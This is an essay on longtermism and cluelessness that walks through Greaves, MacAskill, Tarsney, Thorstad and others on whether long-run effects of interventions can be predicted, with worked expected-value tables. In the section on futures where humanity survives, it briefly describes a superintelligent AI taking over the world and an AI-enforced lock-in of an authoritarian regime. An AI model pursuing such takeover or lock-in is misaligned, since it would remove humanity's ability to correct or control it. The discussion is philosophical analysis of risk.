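# Whether interventions for the long-term future can be predictably good

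## Predicting the effect of an act rather than the far future

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future are a main consideration in what we ought to do or, in its strong form, the dominant one. Its advocates, including the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, start from how large the future could be. Humanity could last for millions of years. If it does, nearly all the happiness and suffering it ever produces will come after the next century, and even a slight improvement to that future could outweigh anything we might do for people alive today.

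A natural objection to long-term interventions is that nobody can predict the far future. Tarsney (2019), in the talk *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, asked what an educated person of the sixteenth century would have predicted about 2019. Predicting the next million years would be much harder. Sceptics infer that we should concentrate on effects we can foresee.

Longtermists reply that predicting the far future is the wrong task. Someone choosing an intervention (an act or programme meant to change the world) needs to know what difference it would make compared with not doing it. That difference is a causal effect, and one can sometimes estimate it with very little idea of how things will go overall. A doctor can have good grounds for thinking that a drug lowers a patient's risk of a stroke without knowing how long she will live. Conversely, Tarsney is confident that our local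 supercluster will still contain more than a million galaxies in a million years, but this forecast doesn't help anyone decide what to do, because no one can change the outcome.

### The formula and an illustration

Two terms make the reply exact. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, summed over all the outcomes. To compare act A with act B, take each outcome s, ask how much more probable A makes it than B does, multiply that difference by the outcome's value V(s), and add up the results:

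**Value of A over B = Σₛ [P(s given A) − P(s given B)] × V(s)**

When we compare the expected values of two acts, anything equally probable under both cancels out, however important or uncertain it is. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, uses this point against Fred Feldman, who assumed that we must calculate each act's expected value before we can say which is higher. She points out that this far harder calculation is unnecessary.

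Invented figures can illustrate the formula. Suppose the future will hold 10¹⁶ lives if humanity survives (ten billion people a century for a hundred million years) and none if it doesn't, and that the risk of extinction is 10%. A programme has a 60% chance of cutting that risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction in risk is therefore (0.6 − 0.4) × one in a million, or 0.2 in a million. Multiplying this by 10¹⁶ lives gives an expected gain of 2 billion lives. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

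| Chance of lowering the risk | Chance of raising it | Size of the cut | Size of the rise | Change in expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | +2 billion |
| 40% | 60% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | −2 billion |
| 60% | 40% | 1 in a million | 1.5 in a million | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 1 in a million | 2 in a million | −2 billion |
| 40% | 60% | 2 in a million | 1 in a million | +2 billion |

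The 10% is not part of the sum and only limits how much risk there is to remove. The number of future lives scales the benefit and the harm equally, so it doesn't affect which is larger. That depends on the split between 60 and 40 and on the relative size of the two changes. Each percentage point that moves from the helpful side to the harmful side reduces the expected gain by 200 million lives. The split is a guess, and overestimating the helpful side by ten points would be enough to eliminate the gain in the top row.

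In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) bases his model of longtermist interventions on the same quantity, which is the probability of reaching some desirable state given the intervention, minus its probability given another use of the money. He notes that this difference can be negative, but that an agent would consider the intervention only if she judged it to be positive. Much of the dispute is over whether she can make that judgment.

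The reply narrows the problem but leaves much of it unsolved. G. E. Moore had already raised a causal version of the doubt in 1903, when he wrote that we know too little about causes to tell how the effects of two acts will probably differ, except within a short time. Longtermists usually answer that some states, such as extinction, tend to persist once the world has entered them, so an effect on this century is also an effect on later ones. But an effect can last without mattering. Tarsney observes that if he buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, he can be fairly sure of having made a difference a million years from now, but not an important one.

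An act's effect is also hard to check because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, which we never observe. As Tarsney says, nobody can run a randomised trial on the course of history. Hajek goes further in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, arguing that talk of the act with "the best consequences" either makes no sense or relies on a startling metaphysical assumption about what would have happened. Using credences makes this less of a problem, because the formula needs only a probability for each outcome under each act, but those probabilities mostly go untested.

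### Three ways to backfire

An intervention backfires when it makes things worse on balance than its absence would have. The formula has room for this in three places.

The intervention may change the probability of its target outcome in the opposite direction from what its designers intended. This is the 40% branch of the illustration. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, gives the example of AI safety work that makes AI companies complacent and so raises the risk that AI will disempower humanity.

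An intervention may move its target as intended and still have side effects on other outcomes. Suppose a programme is certain to cut extinction risk by one in a million, which on its own would be worth 10 billion expected lives. Suppose it also shifts a two-in-a-million probability from a future of full value to a lasting one with half the value. That side effect loses the equivalent of 10 billion expected lives, which cancels the benefit. DiGiovanni mentions that safety work might lower the risk of an AI takeover but make extinction by another route more likely, such as a war between great powers with new weapons of mass destruction.

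The programme may also have exactly the effect it was meant to have, but its designers may have misjudged which outcome is better. In that case the probabilities are right but V(s) is wrong. DiGiovanni gives the example of space settlement. He thinks it is unclear whether settlement by humans would be better than settlement by misaligned AI (AI with goals at odds with ours), because these are broad categories that could differ systematically in so many ways.

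DiGiovanni, who credits the framework to Anni Leskelä, distinguishes two kinds of robustness. An intervention has *implementation robustness* if it changes its target in the intended direction without changing other things in ways that might outweigh the benefit. It has *outcome robustness* if the intended change would be an improvement. By "robust" he means that the argument for the intervention doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, above all undiscovered ways it could backfire. He warns that people easily mistake establishing one kind of robustness for establishing both.

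Doubts about the programme's effect and about the future's value also compound. If someone is 70% confident that the surviving future is worth 10¹⁶ good lives and 30% confident that it is equally bad, its expected value is 0.4 of the full figure, and the 60/40 programme's gain falls from 2 billion to 800 million. That is 8% of the 10 billion it would have gained if both judgements had been certain, before considering side effects.

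### What "predictably good" can mean

People who ask whether an intervention is predictably good may have any of three things in mind.

- **Positive in expectation:** the sum in the formula comes out above zero on one's best credences.
- **More likely than not to help:** the chance that the intervention makes things better exceeds the chance that it makes them worse.
- **Better under every credence the evidence allows:** the sum comes out above zero on any assignment of probabilities that a reasonable person could hold on the same evidence.

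A programme can be likely to help and still have negative expected value. One with a 60% chance of cutting the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by two in a million will probably help, but it has an expected loss of 2 billion lives. A programme with a 40% chance of cutting the risk by two in a million and a 60% chance of raising it by one in a million will probably do harm, but its expected value is positive. The original programme, which would either cut or raise the risk by one in a million, can fail the most demanding standard if the evidence permits any probability of success from 45% to 60%. Its expected value then ranges from a loss of 1 billion lives to a gain of 2 billion, so it fails, although someone whose own best guess is 60% would call it good. Greaves represents such unsettled evidence with a set of probability functions instead of a single one, an approach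 called imprecise credences.

The phrase "more likely than not to help" is ambiguous in another way. The illustrative programme is more likely than not to lower the *risk* of extinction, but that does not mean it is more likely than not to make actual history go better. A shift of one in a million will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives. The programme also hires people, moves money, delays trains and introduces future spouses to each other, and the effects of those changes will continue for centuries. Nobody knows whether these effects are good or bad on balance, and the same is true of everything else we do.

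### Simple cluelessness

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman turned this thought into an argument against consequentialism, the theory that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. Shiller quotes Lenman's central story in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. A bandit named Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC, and on a whim spares a pregnant woman named Angie. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler's victims are also victims of Richard's decision to spare her.

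Lenman uses Hitler only as a vivid example. His argument rests on the fact that some acts change who will exist, and that such changes multiply. Each person who lives in place of another has different children, and affects when and with whom other people have theirs, so a few altered identities in one generation lead to more in the next and eventually to a different population. Different people do different things, some of them momentous. Lenman concludes that we are ignorant of nearly all the consequences of what we do, and that a theory that judges acts by their consequences therefore can't guide us. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare applies the same reasoning to Hitler's own acts. His starting the Holocaust also changed who would later exist, so a consequentialist would have to say that it is very nearly inscrutable whether he acted wrongly. It plainly isn't inscrutable, so on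 this argument consequentialism is false.

Greaves accepts much of this, and adds that it should worry anyone who gives consequences any weight. In her example, a person stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both are then a little later everywhere they go that day, and they delay or hurry a great many other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds is overwhelmingly likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. The helper has therefore caused one child to exist instead of another, and is causally responsible for the difference between everything the two would have done. That difference is very likely to matter more than helping the old lady cross safely.

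Greaves argues that these remote effects don't shrink to nothing, because the number of identities that an act affects grows from one generation to the next. She is rejecting the view of J. J. C. Smart, who thought the effects die away like the outermost ripples on a pond, and a similar suggestion by Moore. She also uses the theory of random walks to argue that we can't count on the good and bad effects to actually cancel out. If a marker moves one step left or right on each toss of a fair coin, its average position over many repetitions of the whole game is zero, but its average *distance* from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. That distance is about 80 steps after ten thousand tosses and about 800 after a million. Similarly, a long string of unrelated good and bad effects partly cancels out, but the total still tends to end up far from zero in one direction or the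 other. Greaves concludes that we can never be justified in a credence much above 50% that one act will actually turn out better than another.

If "predictably good" meant more likely than not to improve actual history, neither helping an old lady nor preventing extinction would qualify. But an act can still be predictably good in expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. For any story in which it does, there is a precise counterpart in which not helping her has that result. We have no reason to believe one story more than the other, so our credences in them should be equal. The dictator is then as probable given A as given B, and his term cancels out of the formula. The same holds for every other unforeseeable effect of this kind, so the expected difference between the acts depends only on their foreseeable effects.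 Greaves calls this predicament simple cluelessness and does not consider it a problem.

Lenman had anticipated this move. It relies on a principle of indifference, a rule that we should give equal credence to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another, and the general form of this rule contradicts itself. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf and we know only that each book has a cover of a single colour, the chance of red seems to be one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but much less when they are red, blue, green, yellow and so on. Greaves grants that the unrestricted rule is false but denies that every restricted version must be. Doctors who interpret medical trials often start from a "flat" prior, which is a form of indifference, and someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds to follow their advice. She admits that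 nobody can yet state the right restrictions, but thinks that the mirror-image stories about the old lady are a clear case where some version applies. That seems right, because it is hard to imagine what would justify a 90% credence that courtesy, rather than its absence, leads to dictators.

Burch-Brown (2014) gives a different reply to Lenman in *Clues for Consequentialists*, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that we have good reason to adopt strategies based on them. This argument supports kindness, which people have practised for a long time, more than it supports untried programmes whose main results are centuries away.

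Shiller questions whether the remote effects exist at all. If genuine chance is common in nature, an act narrows a vast collection of possible futures rather than selecting one, and those that remain may look much like a random sample of the whole. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't change its chance of being on top after a fair shuffle. Similarly, Richard's mercy may have made Hitler himself possible while barely changing the probability of *someone like* Hitler. The argument depends on chance events being ubiquitous, which physics may or may not bear out. It also concerns routine acts, whose connection to large events is haphazard, and doesn't obviously extend to interventions designed to push events in a particular direction.

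### Complex cluelessness

The mirror-image reasoning works because the person helping the old lady has nothing specific to go on. Greaves thinks that the trouble becomes real when there is too much. She speaks of complex cluelessness when a choice between two acts meets three conditions:

- we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the other;
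- we have some reasons to think the opposite;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example, the Against Malaria Foundation, doesn't appear to concern the far future. It gives out insecticide-treated bed nets, and charity evaluators have ranked it among the most cost-effective charities because it prevents the deaths of young children. In slides on the same argument, Greaves puts the cost at $3,000 for each child saved. She counts each child as 60 quality-adjusted life years (a unit equal to one year in full health), which comes to only $50 a year. The calculation leaves out later effects. A child who survives adds one person to the population for decades and will probably have children of her own, though lower child mortality also changes how many children people choose to have. A larger population may be good or, if overpopulation is a serious enough problem,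 bad. Outside money for clinics and nets may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves, a concern Greaves takes from Emily Clough. Changes in a country's wealth might also affect the risk of human extinction. Greaves thinks the total of such effects is almost certainly larger in size than 60 life years, and that we don't know whether it is positive or negative, even in expectation.

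Indifference does not help here, because the arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are not symmetrical. They involve different evidence about different mechanisms, and no plausible principle requires us to settle on 50% whenever a debate is inconclusive. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the contrast with the old lady, arguing that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is more of a problem than Greaves believes.

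A donor therefore can't avoid the problem by turning to near-term charity, which has long-run effects whether or not anyone intends them. Longtermist programmes face the same problem. DiGiovanni's worry about complacent AI companies is a specific reason to expect harm, and there is no matching reason to expect benefit that would cancel it out. The 60/40 split in the illustration represents this kind of judgement, and it is unclear where such a number could come from.

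Greaves is tentative about how deep the difficulty goes. She allows that a sceptic may be right that a rational person settles on some credence, by whatever means, and then chooses by expected value. She also notes that her three conditions hold for many ordinary decisions, such as whether to go to war, introduce a tax, have children or give up caffeine, and that most of us make such decisions without feeling paralysed. She suggests that either some would-be donors are more paralysed than they should be, or the three conditions don't capture what is bothering them. One difference is that a person who takes the wrong job usually finds out and can often leave, while a donor who funds a programme for its effects over the next million years will not learn what those effects were.

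## The case that lasting states make long-run good predictable

Donors who will never see a programme's long-run results need some other reason to expect them to be good. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) offer one in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that the next few decades could settle some features of the world for a very long time. If so, a forecast that reaches only decades ahead can support a conclusion about the next thousand or million years. A version of the paper appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection by supporters and critics of the view.

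Greaves and MacAskill are responding to what they call the washing-out hypothesis, which says that the expected size of an act's effects shrinks towards zero over time. If it shrinks fast enough, near-term effects make up most of the act's expected value, however large the future is. The hypothesis is only about expected effects, so it is compatible with Greaves's point that even helping an old lady across the road changes who is born for centuries. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the hypothesis is true of some decisions, but they need only one available option for which it is false, provided that option does far more expected good than the best near-term spending.

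### Persistent states

Let S be the set of all the states the world could be in at one moment, specified in full physical detail. History is then a path through S. Greaves and MacAskill define a persistent state as a subset A of S such that, if the world is in A, the expected time it stays there is extremely long. They called these "attractor states" in the 2019 version of their paper. Lock-in is a civilisation's entry into such a state, for instance when one set of ruling values becomes permanent.

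Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, compare the world to a windy putting green. While a golf ball is on the turf, the wind keeps rolling it about, but if it drops into a hole it stays there. An act can have a lasting expected effect for the same reason, if four conditions hold:

- there are two or more persistent states that differ significantly in value;
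- the world is not yet in any of them;
- it might settle into one of them in the foreseeable future;
- something we can do now changes the probability that it ends up in a better one rather than a worse one.

Extinction is the clearest persistent state, since humanity has almost no chance of evolving a second time. Greaves and MacAskill count survival as another. Mammalian species last between half a million and six million years on average, and mass extinctions come only once every 30 to 100 million years. These figures leave out human-made dangers, such as engineered viruses, and Greaves and colleagues say that survival is less persistent than extinction. Survival also doesn't quite fit the second condition, because humanity is already in that state. Preventing extinction keeps humanity in one persistent state and out of another. The reasoning is otherwise the same, although later disasters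 could still undo the gain, a possibility Tarsney includes in his model.

### The number of lives at stake

Greaves and MacAskill compare long-term with near-term spending by estimating the benefit of spending $100 on each. For near-term spending, they use bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They leave out the nets' long-run effects. For a long-term programme, they multiply the reduction in risk that $100 buys by the expected number of future lives, for which they use three values.

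- **Main estimate, 10²⁴ lives.** They believe any reasonable estimate is at least this high. A credence of 0.01% that biological humans will fill the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives on its own.
- **Low estimate, 10¹⁸ lives.** This corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence that humans will settle the solar system, with no credence in wider settlement or in conscious digital minds.
- **Restricted estimate, 10¹⁴ lives.** This is ten billion people a century for a million years, with nobody leaving Earth.

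They include the two smaller values because they don't want the case to depend entirely on tiny credences in speculative futures.

### Preventing extinction

NASA began its Spaceguard Survey of near-Earth asteroids in 1996. By 2012 it had spent $71 million and tracked over 90% of those at least a kilometre wide. Across more than 99% of the sky, it had tracked all of those at least ten kilometres wide. Greaves and MacAskill assume that a ten-kilometre asteroid impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth, because we could try to deflect the asteroid or stock bunkers with food. They take both assumptions from Newberry and consider them fairly conservative. On these inputs, the survey reduced extinction risk by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100. On the restricted estimate, that is worth 0.05 lives per $100, twice the figure for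 bed nets.

Further searching would achieve less for the money. Ord puts the remaining chance of such an impact in the next hundred years at 1 in 150 million, and Newberry estimates that finding the remaining large asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion. Multiplying 1 in 150 million by 1% and then by 5% gives a total risk reduction of about 3 × 10⁻¹². Each $100 would therefore save 0.3 lives on the low estimate, but only 0.00003 on the restricted one.

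Greaves and colleagues reach a much more favourable result using figures from Matheny, who supposed that a $20 billion deflection system could halve the century's risk from an extinction-level asteroid, from one in a million to one in two million. With 10¹⁴ future lives, this saves 50 million of them at $400 each, or 0.25 lives per $100. That is more than 8,000 times what Greaves and MacAskill get for further searching with the same number of future lives, mainly because their inputs imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 15 billion, compared with Matheny's one in a million. Although the physics of asteroids is well understood, the cost of saving a life still depends heavily on assumptions about human survival after an impact.

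For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill use estimates from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose three methods put the risk of extinction over the next century between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill exclude one method as flawed, although including it would have helped their case, and take the geometric mean of the other two, which is about 1 in 22,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also drew on World Bank figures to estimate that spending $250 billion on stronger health systems would cut the risk by at least 1% in relative terms. Greaves and MacAskill call this very conservative, because the cost is at the top of the expected range and the programme isn't designed specifically to prevent extinction. On the restricted estimate, this gives 0.02 lives per $100, slightly below bed nets.

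### Choosing among futures in which humanity survives

The other class of examples concerns how good a long future will be, assuming there is one. Greaves and MacAskill concentrate on artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Such a system could take over the world to pursue its own aims, or an authoritarian state could build one with a large enough lead to dominate everyone else. The state could then use an AI police force to prevent rebellion and an AI army to make a coup impossible, and its ruler could hand power to a successor system designed to pursue his goals.

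Past regimes have fallen because rulers died, heirs changed their minds or subjects revolted. A superintelligent ruler could copy itself indefinitely and watch every part of society, so its goals could last as long as civilisation does. Greaves and MacAskill think such a civilisation could have an enormous population, since settling other star systems would help with almost any goal. Many of the inhabitants might be digital, and Greaves and MacAskill think their welfare would probably matter too.

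These examples make the case less dependent on a disputed moral view. Someone who thinks it is good to improve people's lives, but not to create more happy people, may not regard extinction as a great loss. Someone who expects future lives to be bad on balance may even welcome it. Either could still want to improve a future that will happen anyway. Greaves and colleagues also include climate change, because it could slow economic growth indefinitely and do irreversible damage to species and coral reefs, but they give no cost estimate for it.

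Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of reducing risk from AI. They report that experts tend to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1–10%, and that the median answer in one survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%. To be cautious, they use 0.1% for the coming century. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, which gives an absolute reduction of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The 1% is their own judgement. They also stress that the field received little money when they wrote, with the only major foundation focused on it spending under $30 million a year.

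The table sets out their results as lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100. The column for risk follows from their inputs.

| Use of $100 | Reduction in risk | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey to 2012 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
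| Stronger health systems | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bed nets, near-term effect only | – | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Every long-term programme in the table beats bed nets on the main and low estimates. On the restricted estimate, AI work is the only programme still open to donors that beats bed nets, and it has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can track an asteroid and calculate its path. Doctors know a good deal about how health systems contain outbreaks, though estimates of the risk itself differ by a factor of 12,000. The AI surveys cover how large the danger is but don't help estimate how much of it a billion dollars would remove.

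Greaves and MacAskill name three points as the weakest in their case: the treatment of cluelessness, the worry that expected value gives too much weight to tiny probabilities, and the cost-effectiveness numbers. On their figures, $1 billion of AI spending has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. The spending will almost certainly not avert one, so if it is predictably good, it is so only in expectation.

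### Replies to cluelessness

Greaves and MacAskill treat cluelessness as several separate objections. They accept Greaves's earlier argument that simple cluelessness is harmless in everyday choices. They add that the case for AI safety work rests on the chance that the work makes AI safer, as intended, and not on accidents such as who happens to be born. They admit severe uncertainty, but think it would be too pessimistic to insist that the work is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse.

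They next consider what they call conscious unawareness, which is knowing that one has failed to think of many relevant possibilities. They imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. These people would probably not have thought of the benefits of science, and they might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. We could be making a similar mistake.

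Greaves and MacAskill don't think this calls for a different way of making decisions. They compare a model that omits some fine detail to a model whose user lacks information about which state the world is in. In both cases, knowing more might change the decision, but the decision should be judged by whether it is rational given what the person knows now. For possibilities missing from the model altogether, they suggest adding a catch-all state for everything one hasn't thought of. There may also be better options that nobody has conceived of, but this doesn't count against a judgement about the options we have. They believe their estimates are still reasonable after allowing for all this.

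This reply is a better defense of the donor's rationality than of her predictions. A medieval crusader could have included a catch-all state, chosen rationally on his evidence and still done great harm. Using the catch-all state in a calculation also requires assigning it a probability and a value under each option, and Greaves and MacAskill don't explain how to do that.

The objection from arbitrariness is that the evidence constrains the probabilities so little that the case for strong longtermism is merely an expression of its authors' opinions. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this objection, but they answer that a set of credences can be unreasonable even if nobody has a conclusive argument against it. For example, someone could think that AI spending does less good than bed nets if she expected only 10¹⁴ future people, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.001% and thought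 that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. The absolute reduction would then be one in ten billion, which is worth 10,000 lives per $1 billion, or 0.001 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable, but they acknowledge that others disagree, and they call for more research on the numbers.

Greaves and MacAskill give much the same answer to imprecise credences. If some probability functions in a person's set favour AI work and others favour bed nets, it isn't definitely true that AI work is better. But they think no reasonable set contains a function on which AI work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. They concede that this is less clear than the claim about a single precise credence. DiGiovanni rejects it and holds that the evidence doesn't settle even whether the effect is good or bad.

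Greaves and MacAskill's last reply concerns ambiguity aversion, a preference for gambles with known odds. Someone with this preference would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. She might prefer bed nets to AI safety for a similar reason. They regard the preference as irrational. They also argue that an altruist who has it should care about ambiguity in how the world turns out, not in how much difference she makes herself. Suppose she will receive $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. Adding a bet that pays $100 if the same ball is black removes the ambiguity from her total winnings, though that bet is ambiguous on its own. The risk of extinction is already very uncertain, and they see no reason to think that preparing for pandemics makes it more uncertain.

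### Pockets of predictability

In 2020 Greaves responded to her worry about complex cluelessness by suggesting that donors choose interventions for their long-run effects from the start. This helps only if long-run effects are easier to judge when they are a programme's purpose. Persistent states give a reason to think they sometimes are. Evaluating bed nets over the long run requires combining their effects on population, politics and economic growth, then working out how all of these affect later centuries. With asteroid detection, one can start from a single route to a single outcome, although side effects still count.

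Schubert (2022), in *Against cluelessness*, makes a similar case for "pockets of predictability". He accepts that we know little about the long-term future, but argues that we can plausibly predict the long-term effects of some interventions. His examples are work on near-term existential risks, work on AI lock-in, and efforts to build the effective altruism community's capacity. Unlike the others, the last has long-run value that depends on how the community later uses that capacity. Greaves and MacAskill also mention funding research and saving money for later as ways to benefit the future indirectly.

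If the case for longtermism needs only a few areas where long-run effects are predictable, longtermism may apply to fewer decisions than its supporters hope. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal view that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive one, and don't firmly conclude which is more plausible. A donor who accepts only the minimal view could fund asteroid detection for the sake of the distant future without believing that she can judge the distant effects of a school or a tax reform.

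### Which way the act pushes

Persistence explains why an effect lasts, but not whether an act makes the better state more likely. The fourth condition in Greaves and MacAskill's argument assumes that some available act does. Someone who taps a golf ball lying between two holes can be sure the result will last without knowing which hole the ball will fall into. If it falls into the wrong one, the harm will last as long as the benefit would have.

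The support for this condition differs between the examples. We can be fairly sure that finding a dangerous asteroid early improves our chances of surviving it. But we can call survival the better state only if we accept that future lives will be good on average and that it is good for more of them to exist, which is disputed. Greaves and MacAskill make both assumptions in their calculations. AI work depends less on them, because a large population may exist whether or not the work succeeds, but it is harder to tell whether a particular programme will make AI safer.

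Greaves and MacAskill get the figure of 0.001 lives by making the risk and the benefit very small while still assuming that the spending helps, so it doesn't settle whether the spending is predictably good. On the restricted estimate, their result of 100 lives per $100 would have to be divided by 4,000 to match bed nets. Doubt about whether the spending lowers or raises the risk can erase that advantage much more easily. Suppose that AI spending has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by the amount they estimate and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected gain falls to 20 lives. If the chance of lowering the risk is 50%, the expected gain is zero, and at 49% there is an expected loss of 2 lives.

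A reasonable person could hold any of those three credences about a programme when nobody understands well how it works. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to think success no more likely than failure. That is plausible as a general rule about people who try to achieve something, but it is a weak reason to choose 60% over 49%. The choice matters more if the future is larger. On the main estimate, a 49% chance of success means an expected loss of 20 billion lives for every $100 spent.

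## The case that effects fade before the far future

Spending $100 can gain or lose billions of expected lives only if its effect lasts for much of humanity's future. Many critics of longtermism doubt that it would, because they think the effects of most acts fade before the far future (the washing-out hypothesis). They therefore think near-term results usually decide whether an act is worth doing. If they are right, a donor can mostly ignore the far future and has less reason to fear harming it.

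An act's expected effect can shrink for several reasons. Later events may undo the change it makes, or might have brought about the same change anyway. The change may be about as likely to do harm as good. Very large changes may also be so improbable that they add almost nothing to the act's expected value.

### Thorstad's three limits

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks how many decisions should put long-run effects first. His test is whether the option that is best given our evidence has expected long-term benefits larger than the expected short-term effects of any option. He thinks this may sometimes be true, but that rapid diminution, washing out and unawareness of options make it uncommon.

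Rapid diminution means that the probability of a long-term effect falls faster than its size grows. In Thorstad's example, long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance of saving more than 50 lives is then less than one in a million, and astronomically large effects add practically nothing to the expected value.

Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, uses invented numbers to show how much a donation's expected value depends on how fast the probability of a benefit falls as the benefit grows. In his first example, a $100,000 donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a trillion extra happy lives, a one-in-ten-trillion chance of leading to ten trillion, and so on. Each step adds one expected life, so the total is 5 lives if the series stops at 10¹⁶ lives and 39 if it stops at 10⁵⁰. In the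 second, the first chance is only one in ten quadrillion, and each tenfold increase in lives is twenty times less likely than the last. The steps add 1/10,000 of a life, 1/20,000, 1/40,000 and so on, so the total never exceeds 1/5,000 of a life, however far the series goes.

Thorstad thinks the faster fall is usual, and draws on persistence studies, which look for lasting effects of historical events. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least affected areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Possible exceptions include the African slave trade, which may have lastingly reduced trust and prosperity in the hardest-hit regions, and the plough, which may have increased the division of labour between men and women.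 Thorstad answers that such findings are rare and often disputed, and that most concern events whose short-term effects were just as important.

This evidence comes from societies that survived. Hiroshima could recover because the rest of Japan was still there, whereas nobody could repopulate the Earth after human extinction. The studies therefore give reason to doubt that a new school or law would shape the next million years, but they provide little evidence about how long the effect of preventing extinction would last.

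Thorstad uses "washing out" more narrowly than Greaves and MacAskill do, to mean that possible benefits and possible harms largely cancel in expectation. An earlier version of *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad 2021) discusses charities that prevent childhood blindness. Nick Beckstead had suggested that their long-term benefits might outweigh the benefit to the children. A child who keeps her sight might fight climate change or found a world government. She might also become one of the world's greatest polluters or oppose that government, which could turn into a tyranny. Thorstad thinks our probabilities for such effects should be nearly symmetrical around zero because we have so little evidence about them.

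Unreliable forecasts have a similar effect, and forecasts tend to get worse as they reach further ahead. Thorstad illustrates this with a model from Gabaix and Laibson. A forecast of an act's value equals the true value plus a random error, and before seeing the forecast we expect good and bad values equally. Our best estimate is then the forecast multiplied by

**D = 1 / (1 + variance of the error / variance of the values we thought possible)**

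where variance measures how widely something is spread. As an illustration, suppose that the error has 99 times the variance of the values. D is then 0.01, and a forecast gain of 1,000 lives shrinks to 10. If the values we thought possible had a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, the chance that the act does any good at all is only 50.4%.

D gets closer to zero as the error grows but never reaches it. Poor forecasting therefore defeats longtermism only if the error grows fast enough to offset the growing stakes. The model keeps the sign of the forecast only because it starts from a neutral expectation. If we had started by expecting a loss of 20 lives, perhaps because meddling with complicated systems often goes wrong, the same forecast would leave us expecting a loss of about 10.

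Thorstad's third limit is that we don't know all our options. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness, on exactly the right days, would greatly improve the long-term future, but a donor with $5,000 can't choose that option if she has never thought of it. In practice, she is choosing among half a dozen well-known charities. The fewer options she knows of, the less likely it is that one of them has enormous long-run value. This is a good reason to doubt that long-run effects dominate most decisions but, as Greaves and MacAskill argued, it doesn't count against the options we already know about.

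Thorstad's main exception is the Spaceguard Survey, because extinction is permanent, astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, and Congress knew of a workable programme. He estimates that the survey cost about $7 per future life, using the lowest figure he cites for expected future lives, 10¹³. But his stated inputs give about $42,000 per life for a $70 million survey that covers one century, even if warning always prevents extinction. He says that asteroids more than a kilometre wide hit the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries, and assumes a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would cause extinction. The $7 estimate appears to leave out the one-in-6,000 chance of an impact. On the corrected figure, the survey costs less per life than the $4,000 for bed nets only if we expect more than about 10¹⁴ future lives.

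He is more doubtful about other work on existential risk, which covers extinction and comparably permanent disasters. If the risks are high, preventing one catastrophe achieves little because another is likely to follow. If they are low, it is hard to find a catastrophe to prevent. Longtermists can escape this dilemma if the risk is high now but will later fall, an idea known as the "time of perils". In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney calls this idea plausible but highly speculative. He points out that most of the risks we worry about today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, and that new technology may bring others.

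### Compounding over a billion years

Schwitzgebel argues that effects more than a billion years away should not influence our decisions. One of his three arguments concerns acts with infinitely many effects, and the other two assume a finite future.

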